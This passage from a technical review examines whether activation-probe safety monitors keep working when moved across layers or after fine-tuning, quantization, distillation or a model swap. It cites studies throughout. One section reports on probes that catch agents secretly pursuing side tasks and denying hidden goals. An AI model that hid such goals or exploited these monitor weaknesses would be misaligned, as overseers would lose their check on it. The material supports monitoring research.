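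This is possible because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1. One probe has the weights (1, 1) and another has (1, −1), so the cosine between them is zero. Both scores depend mainly on the first coordinate, though, and their correlation is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores of two probes is

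r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

A covariance-weighted cosine gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, for truthfulness probes, this measure predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will work on another kind of data. An earlier study had found only a moderate correlation, 0.59, between the ordinary cosine and AUROC on other tasks. The covariance also changes between layers, so even the weighted cosine cannot replace testing the probe on the new layer.

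### Good ranking, useless threshold

A change in the size of the activations can ruin a monitor's threshold without affecting its AUROC, just as a shift can. Suppose a probe's weighted sum w·x averages 1 for harmless inputs and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group and a threshold of 2. The monitor flags about 2% of harmless inputs and misses about 2% of harmful ones. If the activations at another layer point in the same direction but are twice as large, the averages become 2 and 6 and the standard deviation becomes 1. The ranking hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.998. But the average for harmless inputs now equals the threshold, so the monitor flags half of those inputs.

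Moving the same monitor to a layer with activations half the size is more dangerous. The averages become 0.5 and 1.5, and the monitor catches only about 2% of harmful inputs, again with no change in AUROC. Operators will notice many false alarms, but they may take a lack of alarms to mean that there are few harmful inputs. Because the residual stream usually grows with depth, a monitor moved to a later layer will tend to produce too many alarms, and one moved to an earlier layer too few.

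The Sudoku probes failed in a similar way without any change of layer. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the probes at the end of the clues and applied them, unchanged, at each later step of the solution. Exact match fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled up, but AUROC stayed at about 1.0 for layers 4 to 7. Anyone who looked only at exact match would have concluded that the model had lost track of the grid.

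The researchers attribute the fall to the changing proportion of digits present. With 27 clues, the digit is present in 81 of the 243 combinations of group and digit, and by the end it is present in all of them. But this can't be the whole explanation. An AUROC of 1.0 means that the scores for "present" and "absent" do not overlap, so a threshold in the gap between them would still separate them, whatever the proportions, unless the scores themselves had moved. The model presumably adds other information to the stream as the puzzle progresses, which shifts both sets of scores together.

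Threshold failure and reversed ranking can also occur together. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) studied a Greek version of Llama-3.1-8B using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject or the verb comes first in one clause. Probes from roughly layers 5 to 19 worked across that range. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together had an AUROC below 0.5 on a run of earlier layers, so it tended to rank the sentences backwards there. The probes' weights also changed sign around layer 22.

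The researchers emphasise that the late probe labelled 99.3% of verb-first sentences in those early layers as subject-first. But it also gave that label to 98.0% of subject-first sentences, so it was labelling nearly everything the same way. This is a threshold failure, which could happen whether the probe ranked the sentences correctly or in reverse. The AUROC and the change of sign are better evidence of a reversal. The result may not carry over to ordinary monitors, because these probes read only four summary statistics (the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis across tokens) instead of the full activation. New probes also did little better than chance in the last layers, so the late probe had a weak signal to learn from.

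### Choosing a layer by its score

Researchers studying deception, truthfulness and harm commonly train a new probe at each layer and keep the best one. This shows where a property is readable, but not whether a probe trained at one layer works at another. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* to detect whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents a prompt as a test or as real use. They trained probes on six datasets at all 80 layers and kept the layer with the highest AUROC for each dataset. The four strongest probes came from layers 23 and 24, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.83.

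The weakest of the six selected probes used layer 71 and scored 0.64. Nguyen and colleagues see this as further evidence that earlier layers encode the distinction more clearly, but that probe was also trained on different data, so the layer may not be the cause of the lower score. They also reported AUROC on the same data they used to select the layers, which tends to inflate the selected probes' scores. They kept a single threshold for the tests on other datasets, as a deployed monitor would have to.

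Other methods compare layers without using a probe's accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) picks the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group, which is layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the "belief point", the layer at which the average score of positive examples rises most from one layer to the next. In Gemma-2-2B this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. The score is a raw projection onto the probe's direction, so a sudden increase in the residual stream's norm could raise it by itself.

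A high score at an early layer can be misleading. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and found that they separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, so they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. The early probes may detect whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, and ignore the "not".

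The transfer matrix can help expose such shortcuts. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some probes for emotions and their components scored well in very early layers but did poorly when applied to later ones. The paper attributes this to the early probes relying on superficial cues such as sentence length. Given the Gemma results, though, poor transfer is not proof that a probe relied on such cues, because a real signal could also change direction between layers.

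A more direct approach is to choose the layer where the probe performs best on data from a different source. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) did this with probes for errors in language models' calls to external tools. The probes transferred best between two datasets at 50% to 60% of the model's depth, with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.75, ten percentage points higher than in the first layers.

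A probe depth that works well in one model may not suit another model in the same family. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared 11 models. In both the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the layer where probes best detected evaluation awareness moved from late in the small models to early in the large ones.

The best sub-module can also depend on the data. *Layer by layer, module by module* found that probes on vision transformers did best on activations inside the MLP when test images differed strongly from the model's training data, and on the normalised attention output when the difference was small. The output of a whole layer was not the best choice. A sub-module that carries a feature clearly on familiar data may therefore be the wrong one to monitor on unfamiliar data.

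### Waiting until the direction settles

If a direction turns while the model is still building a feature, it might be better to choose a layer after the turning stops. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, formalises this idea with a separation score for each layer ℓ:

S(ℓ) = ‖m₊ − m₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average activations for texts with and without the concept, and the denominator measures how widely the activations scatter around those averages. S often has several peaks when plotted against depth. A concept allocation zone is the stretch of layers from the low point before one peak to the low point after it.

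*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a companion paper by Henry, follows the direction from m₋ to m₊ through each zone and treats the direction at the zone's last layer as settled. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, with about 250 pairs of texts per concept, the directions at the start and end of a zone had an average cosine of only 0.285. Where the direction changed fastest within a zone, the directions at neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about 0.62. A monitor moved by a single layer could therefore lose much of its signal.

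Noise in the estimates can't easily explain this much turning. Henry split the pairs of texts in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 across seven models, but only 0.760 in an eighth, Gemma-2-2B. This check probably understates the noise at the start of a zone, because it used the layer where the concept is clearest. The same check would help anyone comparing probes across layers, since a cosine of 0.7 between two layers means little if two probes from the same layer agree no better. Henry also ignores the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal, such as the one reported for Greek word order, would count as no change.

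The evidence that the handoff layer is a special place to put a probe is much weaker. Henry ablated each direction by removing the activation's component along it, then measured how much of the separation between the two groups remained at the last layer. Ablation worked better at the handoff layer than at the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69%). But the handoff layer is never earlier than the peak, and a later ablation leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

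In one attempt to control for depth, the handoff layer won 361 of 382 comparisons. But that control ablated only one layer, while the handoff method ablated one in every zone. When Henry matched both the number of layers and their depth, the handoff layers won 263 of 493 comparisons (53%), no better than chance. Henry withdrew the original claim and now attributes the advantage to depth. An earlier prediction that the middle of a zone is the best place to intervene also failed.

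None of these tests measured a monitor's accuracy. Henry checked whether the settled direction persists into the next layer, and found an average cosine of 0.828, excluding zones that end at the model's last layer, where the comparison is trivial. Henry did not measure whether the direction lasts until the end of the network. The width of a block in the transfer matrix is more useful than the handoff layer for reusing a monitor at another layer, because it directly shows how far a probe can be moved.

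### Reading several layers at once

A developer can also train probes at several layers and average their scores instead of choosing a single layer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do this to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They train probes at six layers spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and average the scores of those with a training loss below 0.6. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69 on their balanced data, so this cutoff excludes probes that have learned almost nothing.

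Averaging probe scores across layers helps to the extent that the probes make different mistakes. Suppose six probes each have an AUROC of 0.90, with equally large random errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between layers, the average score reaches an AUROC of about 0.95. If the correlation is 0.8, it reaches only 0.92. High correlations are likely because a misleading cue written to the residual stream at one layer is still there several layers later.

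Hollinsworth and colleagues also built probes that combine layers in more flexible ways, including a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. They trained all the probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents that had secret instructions to pursue a side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and read the activations at the answer. The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions. The probes can therefore compete with text monitors, but these comparisons don't measure how much they gain from using several layers.

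The scoring method also deals with part of the threshold problem. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as answers and use the difference between their scores, which cancels any shift that affects both equally. It would not cancel a change of scale. If activations doubled, a difference of 2 would become 4. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. The transformer probe, using a threshold set on the original kind of data, caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

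*Beyond the Final Layer* (2026) reports that a probe combining the layers of a vision transformer, after learning how much attention to give each one, was 5.54 percentage points more accurate than standard linear probing on average over 20 datasets. A probe on a single well-chosen middle layer might have achieved some of that gain.

An ensemble still has to be checked when the model changes, because each probe has its own weights and offset. If activations grow at just one layer, that layer's scores can dominate the average.

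## Keeping a probe when the model is trained further, quantized or distilled

A monitor can become unreliable even at its original layer, because developers keep changing the model. They train it further, store its weights with fewer bits to save memory, or replace it with a successor trained on another model's answers. After most of these changes, each layer still descends from the same layer in the old model, so the old probe runs without an error. Whether it still works depends on how far the change has moved the direction the probe reads.

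### Features during pretraining

Pretraining shows what happens to features when a model's weights change a lot. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at each of seven checkpoints, from random initialization to the final step (143,000). To match features between two checkpoints, they ran the same 20,000 tokens through both, correlated the activations of every pair of features across the two, and looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They accepted a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5. They counted a feature as surviving if an unbroken chain of accepted pairs linked it to the last checkpoint.

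Features that fired broadly were much more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, the researchers ranked the features present at step 1,000 by how widely their activity was spread across tokens. Of the broadest quarter, 43% survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Over the chain's five links, that is about 84% and 36% survival per link. Overall survival in Pythia-410M was similar, at 38% and 0.4%.

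These death rates are probably too high. Stecher et al. trained each dictionary on about 250,000 activations, whereas Gorton used 5 billion for InceptionV1. Even well-trained dictionaries differ in many features if they start from different random weights, so some of the missing features may still have been in the model. Most of the turnover also came early. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold within the first 1% of training, so a developer who adapts a finished model should see much less turnover.

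In each model, about 50 features stayed matched at four or more of the six checkpoints after the random start. By step 1,000, their firing patterns were already close to the final ones, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final directions. Putting the step-1,000 directions back into the final dictionaries of Pythia-160M raised prediction error by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features entirely (0.90). This contrast is partly due to the method, which selects features whose firing patterns match, whatever their directions. Still, these features clearly kept firing on the same tokens while their directions changed, which is when a frozen probe fails and a new one succeeds. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning has the same effect, but did not test it.

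The last layer of Pythia-160M changed abruptly late in training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its number of active features fell from 612 to 39. The average length of its activations rose from 62 to 99, while the largest single value fell from 108 to 15. The model's prediction error kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only performance would have had no reason to recheck a monitor on that layer.

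Components can also exchange roles while the model keeps solving a task in the same way. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed several tasks through Pythia's training. In one, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, head 9 of layer 5 stopped continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", and head 0 of layer 11 began doing so instead.

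The researchers broke the name task into three steps and measured how much of the model's performance depended on each. The scores stayed fairly steady in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. A monitor attached to one head could therefore fail without any visible change in the model's behaviour. Reading the residual stream gives only partial protection, because if the sequence role moves from layer 5 to layer 11, a probe at layer 8 no longer receives the output of the head that performs it.

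### Distillation into a smaller model

"Distillation" can mean two procedures, which affect a probe differently. In the older one, a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's output probabilities. The student usually has fewer layers than the teacher, so their layers have no built-in pairing. In the newer one, a developer fine-tunes a base model on reasoning text written by a stronger model. The fine-tuned model keeps the base model's layers, so a probe trained on the base model can still run on it.

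Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. Both models had to continue a number sequence hidden among other words. The researchers identified the attention heads involved and disabled them one at a time. The percentages show how much this reduced each model's preference for the correct number over the last number in the prompt.

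| Role of the head | Loss in GPT-2 | Loss in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving the number to the end of the prompt | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% |
| Detecting repeated items | 28% | No such head found |

The student does the task with fewer components and depends more on each of them. Its layer 4 MLP seems to do the work of two of the teacher's MLPs, in layers 9 and 10. The main directions of variation in the student's MLP had average cosines of 0.63 and 0.69 with those in the teacher's two. A developer moving a probe from layer 9 of the teacher would first have to find this layer, and matching layers by relative depth would not have located it exactly. In a larger pair, Llama-3.1-8B and a student with 4 billion parameters, the student also depended more on single components. Disabling one reduced the student's performance 2.6 times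 as much as the teacher's on average.

To summarise such comparisons, Haskins and Adams built a score that is higher when matched components have similar activations and similar importance. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 score 0.95 on the number task. That is less impressive given that GPT-2 and DistilBERT score 0.77, even though DistilBERT has a different architecture and learned from a different teacher.

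### Quantization and fine-tuning

The broadest test of frozen probes comes from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, which applies 12 common updates to two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five of the updates are forms of quantization, which rounds a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, to fewer bits. The other seven use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is, trains two thin matrices B and A, and computes

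y = Wx + BAx

Duan used a rank of 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. If W is a square matrix as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream, B and A together have about 115,000 entries, less than 1% of W's 12.8 million.

Duan trained three such adapters: one on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan ran each in two forms, alongside W and merged into it as W + BA. The seventh update, QLoRA, trains a refusal adapter on a model already quantized to four bits.

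The four tasks were detecting harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan calls the XSTest probe the refusal-compliance monitor. For each task, Duan trained probes on the last token of the prompt at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and repeated the training on five overlapping subsamples of the data. The frozen probes then scored the same test prompts in the updated model. There are 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and subsample. Some combinations are missing because three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen. Before the main run, Duan decided to count a loss of 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

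| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantized weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

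The difference between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cut-off for a big drop. At every cut-off Duan used between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantization cells counted as big drops, compared with more than 35% of each kind of fine-tuning cell. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, which tends to preserve its activations too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging an adapter makes almost no difference, as expected, because (W + BA)x equals Wx + BAx apart from rounding.

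There are fewer independent results than cells, because the cells come from 84 combinations of model, task and update, each repeated over six layers and five overlapping subsamples, and the merged adapters nearly duplicate the unmerged ones. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is too large for this to matter. The evidence that QLoRA is worse than ordinary LoRA is weaker, because the QLoRA adapter was trained only to refuse unsafe requests, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training. Comparing QLoRA with the ordinary refusal adapter alone would be fairer.

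### Which probes fail

The four tasks differ even more after fine-tuning than their overall rates suggest, because a third of each task's cells are quantization cells, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. For privacy, for example, 360 of 630 cells had big drops. At least 344 of these must be among the 420 fine-tuning cells, so the rate after fine-tuning is between about 82% and 86%.

| Task | Median AUROC before update | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
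|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% | −7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% | −10 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 28–31% | −12 points |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% | −3 points |

The high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 points. That recall is measured with a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the updated model. With the old threshold, either the recall or the false-positive rate could be worse. The high-stakes prompts are synthetic and built from matched templates, so Duan treats the task as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of performance on real traffic.

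Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy probes are so fragile. Whether a text contains an actual phone number or address is a narrow property, which may lie along directions where activations vary little and which fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the adapters also directly retrained how the model handles personal information. The second reason can't be the main one, because in a smaller set of follow-up tests the privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 in AUROC under each of three updates, including safety training as well as privacy training. The harmfulness probes degraded mainly under safety training and lost only 0.017 under privacy training.

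The XSTest probes changed little even after the model had learned to refuse unsafe requests, and Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour need not make its monitor outdated. But the XSTest labels describe the prompt, not whether the model refuses. The adapter may have changed how the model responds to unsafe prompts without changing the features that identify them. Testing Duan's conclusion would require probes trained on labels for the model's actual refusals.

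*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the directions that control refusal in base models and in their post-trained successors. Post-training changed the direction, and steering the successor with the base model's direction had limited effect. Steering is a different test from detection, but the result suggests that a base model's representation of refusal is less reusable than its representation of unsafe prompts.

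### Moved or lost

A probe may go stale because the model no longer represents the property at that layer, or because it represents it along another direction. Training a new probe on the updated model shows which has happened. Duan did this for 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the drop in score. For example, if a probe's score had dropped from 0.85 to 0.75, a new probe with that recovery would score about 0.848. So in these cells the signal had moved to another direction, and Duan could repair stale probes without new labels.

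Two further checks make it less likely that the losses were an artifact of the setup. Median changes differed by at most 0.024 across three safety adapters trained from different random seeds. In 12 cells, Duan also trained probes on the model's response instead of the prompt, and these lost more AUROC than the prompt probes (0.082 compared with 0.030).

Refitting doesn't always recover so much. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list that assigned a task to each of several names, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. They trained a probe on the residual stream to identify the correct task. As reinforcement learning progressed, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe to the later checkpoint recovered only about half of the loss, bringing accuracy to 0.792. The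 rest of the information may have disappeared from that layer or taken a form that a linear probe can't use.

Reinforcement learning can also change a model very little. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. Activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 between the two versions, and a base probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. The training method is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor needs attention. Before deciding, a developer can measure how much the activations change on a few hundred unlabelled prompts.

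### Large rotations with little loss of accuracy

In his main study, Tsatsos tested probes across two much larger changes. He took the XSTest probe from each of four base models and applied it to a chat model from the same developer and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples. He tested every probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. In the table, "old" is the transferred probe and "new" is a probe trained on the successor model.

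| Base model | AUROC on base | Reasoning model: old, new | Rotation | Chat model: old, new | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872, 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925, 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926, 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938, 0.948 | 17.1° |

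Tsatsos emphasises how the old probe's scores on the successor compare with its scores on the base model, which shows whether the monitor is as good as it was. A developer deciding whether to retrain should compare the old probe with the new one. The new probe is better in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Safe and unsafe prompts are somewhat easier to separate in the successors, so the comparison with the base model hides part of what the old probe loses.

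We can calculate how much a rotation alone should cost. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts have Gaussian distributions with the same spread σ, and their averages are Dσ apart. The difference between the scores of a random unsafe prompt and a random safe one is then also Gaussian, with mean Dσ and standard deviation √2σ. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

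where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For round clouds, a rotation by an angle θ shrinks D to D cos θ.

For the reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-14B, the new probe's AUROC of 0.923 corresponds to a separation of D = 2.02. A rotation of 31.2° has a cosine of 0.855, which would reduce the separation to 1.72 and the AUROC to 0.889. The old probe scored 0.903, equivalent to a separation of 1.84, so it kept about 91% of the separation instead of the predicted 86%.

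Tsatsos made this calculation separately for each group of test prompts and averaged the results. For the four reasoning models, the cosine predicts that the old probes keep 0.82 to 0.86 of the separation, but they kept 0.88 to 0.98. This is probably because real activations do not vary equally in all directions. Rotation into directions along which prompts barely vary changes the angle a lot but the scores very little.

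The extra separation is not well established, though. Of the individual results, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B's is clearly above the prediction, and in the chat models the differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.08. The cosine is best treated as a rough estimate of the loss.

The training that produces reasoning models seems to rotate directions in general by a large angle, not only the one from safe to unsafe. Tsatsos constructed 38 other directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. In the reasoning models, these directions rotated by similar amounts, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in all four model families.

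### What the transferred probes detect

A probe that responds mainly to alarming words could transfer well because the words in the prompt stay the same when the model changes. Tsatsos checked this by training classifiers that saw only the text. The best one, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the base probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20.

On OR-Bench, whose prompts come from other authors, the probes had a smaller advantage over the text classifier. The classifier scored 0.640 and the four probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, with a gap of only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. Transfer still worked about as well on these prompts, with AUROC changes between −0.015 and +0.053, but the transferred probes were partly detecting whether a prompt sounds dangerous. At the default threshold, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign OR-Bench prompts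 that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. On the reasoning models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, although the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.042.

### Why Duan and Tsatsos reach different conclusions

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning, while Tsatsos finds that probes can be reused after changes far larger than a LoRA adapter. Their results agree on XSTest, the only dataset they share. The two studies differ in many other ways.

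| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Chat model | Base model |
| Update | Quantization or a small adapter | Full chat or reasoning training |
| Tasks | Four, including XSTest | Unsafe prompts, in XSTest and OR-Bench |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer, with a fixed-layer check |
| Activation used | Last token | Average of the last eight tokens |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Plain text |

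The choice of task matters. Duan used the same models, updates, layers and token position for both tasks, and fine-tuning caused large drops in 8% to 12% of the XSTest cells and at least 82% of the privacy cells. Tsatsos did not test privacy probes, so his results do not contradict this.

Some of the difference between Duan's tasks comes from where the probes started. The XSTest probes had a median AUROC of 0.993, and a probe at that level has to lose about 35% of its separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05. A privacy probe starting at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. But converting the median losses into separation still leaves a large gap. By the formula above, they correspond to about 8% of the separation for XSTest, 12% for harmfulness and high stakes, and 31% for privacy. (These figures include quantization.)

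Layer selection can't explain why Tsatsos's probes were stable. When he used one fixed layer per model family, the changes on XSTest ranged from −0.019 to +0.027. He also tested a simpler classifier, based on the difference between average activations, at every layer of every network, and its largest drop was 0.030. It is unclear whether choosing a different layer would help on Duan's more fragile tasks. Fine-tuning degraded the probes at most depths, but Duan's breakdown by layer pools all four tasks, so privacy probes could still be stable at some layer.

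The size of the update is also an unlikely explanation. If more training always did more damage, Tsatsos's probes should have degraded more than Duan's. But Duan did not measure rotation, so we can't tell whether the small adapters rotated the privacy direction more than DeepSeek's training rotated the safety direction.

Neither study isolates the effect of token position. The last token of a chat prompt belongs to the template and comes just before the answer, so fine-tuning might change its activations more than those of the words before it. Averaging over eight tokens would dilute such a change. Duan's response probes show that staleness isn't confined to the last prompt token, but they don't test averaging. The studies also differ in starting model and prompt format, and neither separates the effects of these differences.

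The harmfulness results are harder to reconcile than the privacy results. About half of Duan's harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning, while none of Tsatsos's did, even on OR-Bench. The training data could explain this. A probe trained on XSTest can't rely on alarming words alone, whereas Duan's harmfulness prompts come from a general moderation dataset, where those words might be enough. But any of the other differences in the table could also explain it. Running both sets of prompts through the same pair of models, with each choice of token position, would settle much of this with little extra work.

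*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes trained on XSTest degraded after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, but not after it was quantized. Probes based on distances to fixed example prompts held up better. When fine-tuning changes the monitored property itself, a transferred probe can fail completely, as Gilg and colleagues' preference probes did after Qwen was fine-tuned to play a sadist.

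### Reusing a dictionary of features

A monitor built on SAE features depends on the dictionary as well as the probe. Dictionaries often carry over from a base model to its chat version. In an earlier experiment that Tsatsos describes, researchers replaced the activations at one layer of the Mistral-7B chat model with a dictionary's reconstruction of them. The chat model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict text with a dictionary trained on the base model, and 99.01% with one trained on the chat model itself. The transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

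In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained dictionaries at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, then measured how much of the variation in activations the dictionaries failed to explain. The unexplained share rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by only another 2% to 3% when the base model was also replaced with its chat version. The Qwen dictionaries hardly deteriorated, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

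A dictionary can still reconstruct the chat model's activations well even though fine-tuning has changed which features fire on a given input. Galichin and his co-authors call this feature drift. They ran identical tokens through the base and chat models and looked at those for which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were between 13% and 17% of tokens depending on depth. For these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each dictionary uses 100 features per token, so a ratio of 0.25 would mean that the two models share only 40 of them.

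The drift can be severe for a safety monitor. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless instructions, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only five features appeared in both lists. They then used each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal, and removed that direction from the chat model's activations while it answered harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% when they used the chat model's features, but only to about 70% when they used the base model's.

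The prompt format may account for some of the mismatch. The researchers took the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template, but base models have no template, so they took the base model's at a line break. Even so, a monitor that used the base model's 64 features would leave out 59 of the 64 that best distinguish harmful requests in the chat model. A developer can keep the base dictionary, which takes the most compute to train, but should select the features again using activations from the new model.

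## Carrying a probe to a model with different layers

Reusing a probe is harder when a developer replaces the model with one from another company, because the new model's layers weren't derived from the old ones and there may be more or fewer of them. A probe can fail to transfer even when the two models have the same shape. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a probe from one runs on the other without an error. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on multiple-choice trivia questions at the layer 80% of the way through each model and applied them to the same layer of the other model. The average AUROC was 0.480, slightly worse than guessing.

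Individual results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, so some of the moved probes ranked the options backwards. When two models are trained from different random weights, nothing makes coordinate 50 represent the same thing in both. When Bakker and Louizos converted the activations to coordinates shared by both models, the average for the same pair rose to 0.940.

### Describing an input by its distance to examples

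The shared coordinates come from a fixed list of example inputs, called anchors. Both models process the same anchors, and the method describes each new input by how far its activation lies from each anchor's activation:

r(x) = [θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(aₖ))]

θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Here h(x) is the activation for input x, a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, and θ is the angle between two activations. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. A probe trained on these lists from one model can be applied to lists from another. The developer must run the new model once on the anchors but needs no new labels.

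Angles help because they don't depend on how a model orders its coordinates. Suppose an input has the activation (3, 1) and two anchors have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the input and the anchors are about 18° and 72°. In a second model with the same activations but swapped coordinates, the vectors are (1, 3), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the angles are the same. Rotating the whole space or doubling every activation doesn't change the angles either, but adding a constant vector to every activation does.

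Bakker and Louizos built two versions. The local version uses one layer and matches layers by relative depth. The global version joins the activations of all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so there is no layer to choose. Layers with longer activation vectors have more influence in the global version, because the dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer. A layer whose activations are ten times as long as another's contributes 100 times as much to the sum at the same cosine.

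### How much accuracy survives

The global version was tested on trivia and safety tasks with six models, and on mathematics tasks with four. For trivia, the probe reads the activation just before the model answers and predicts which option is correct. For safety, it reads the model's response to a prompt and predicts whether a separate classifier, Llama Guard, would label the response unsafe. For mathematics, it reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right.

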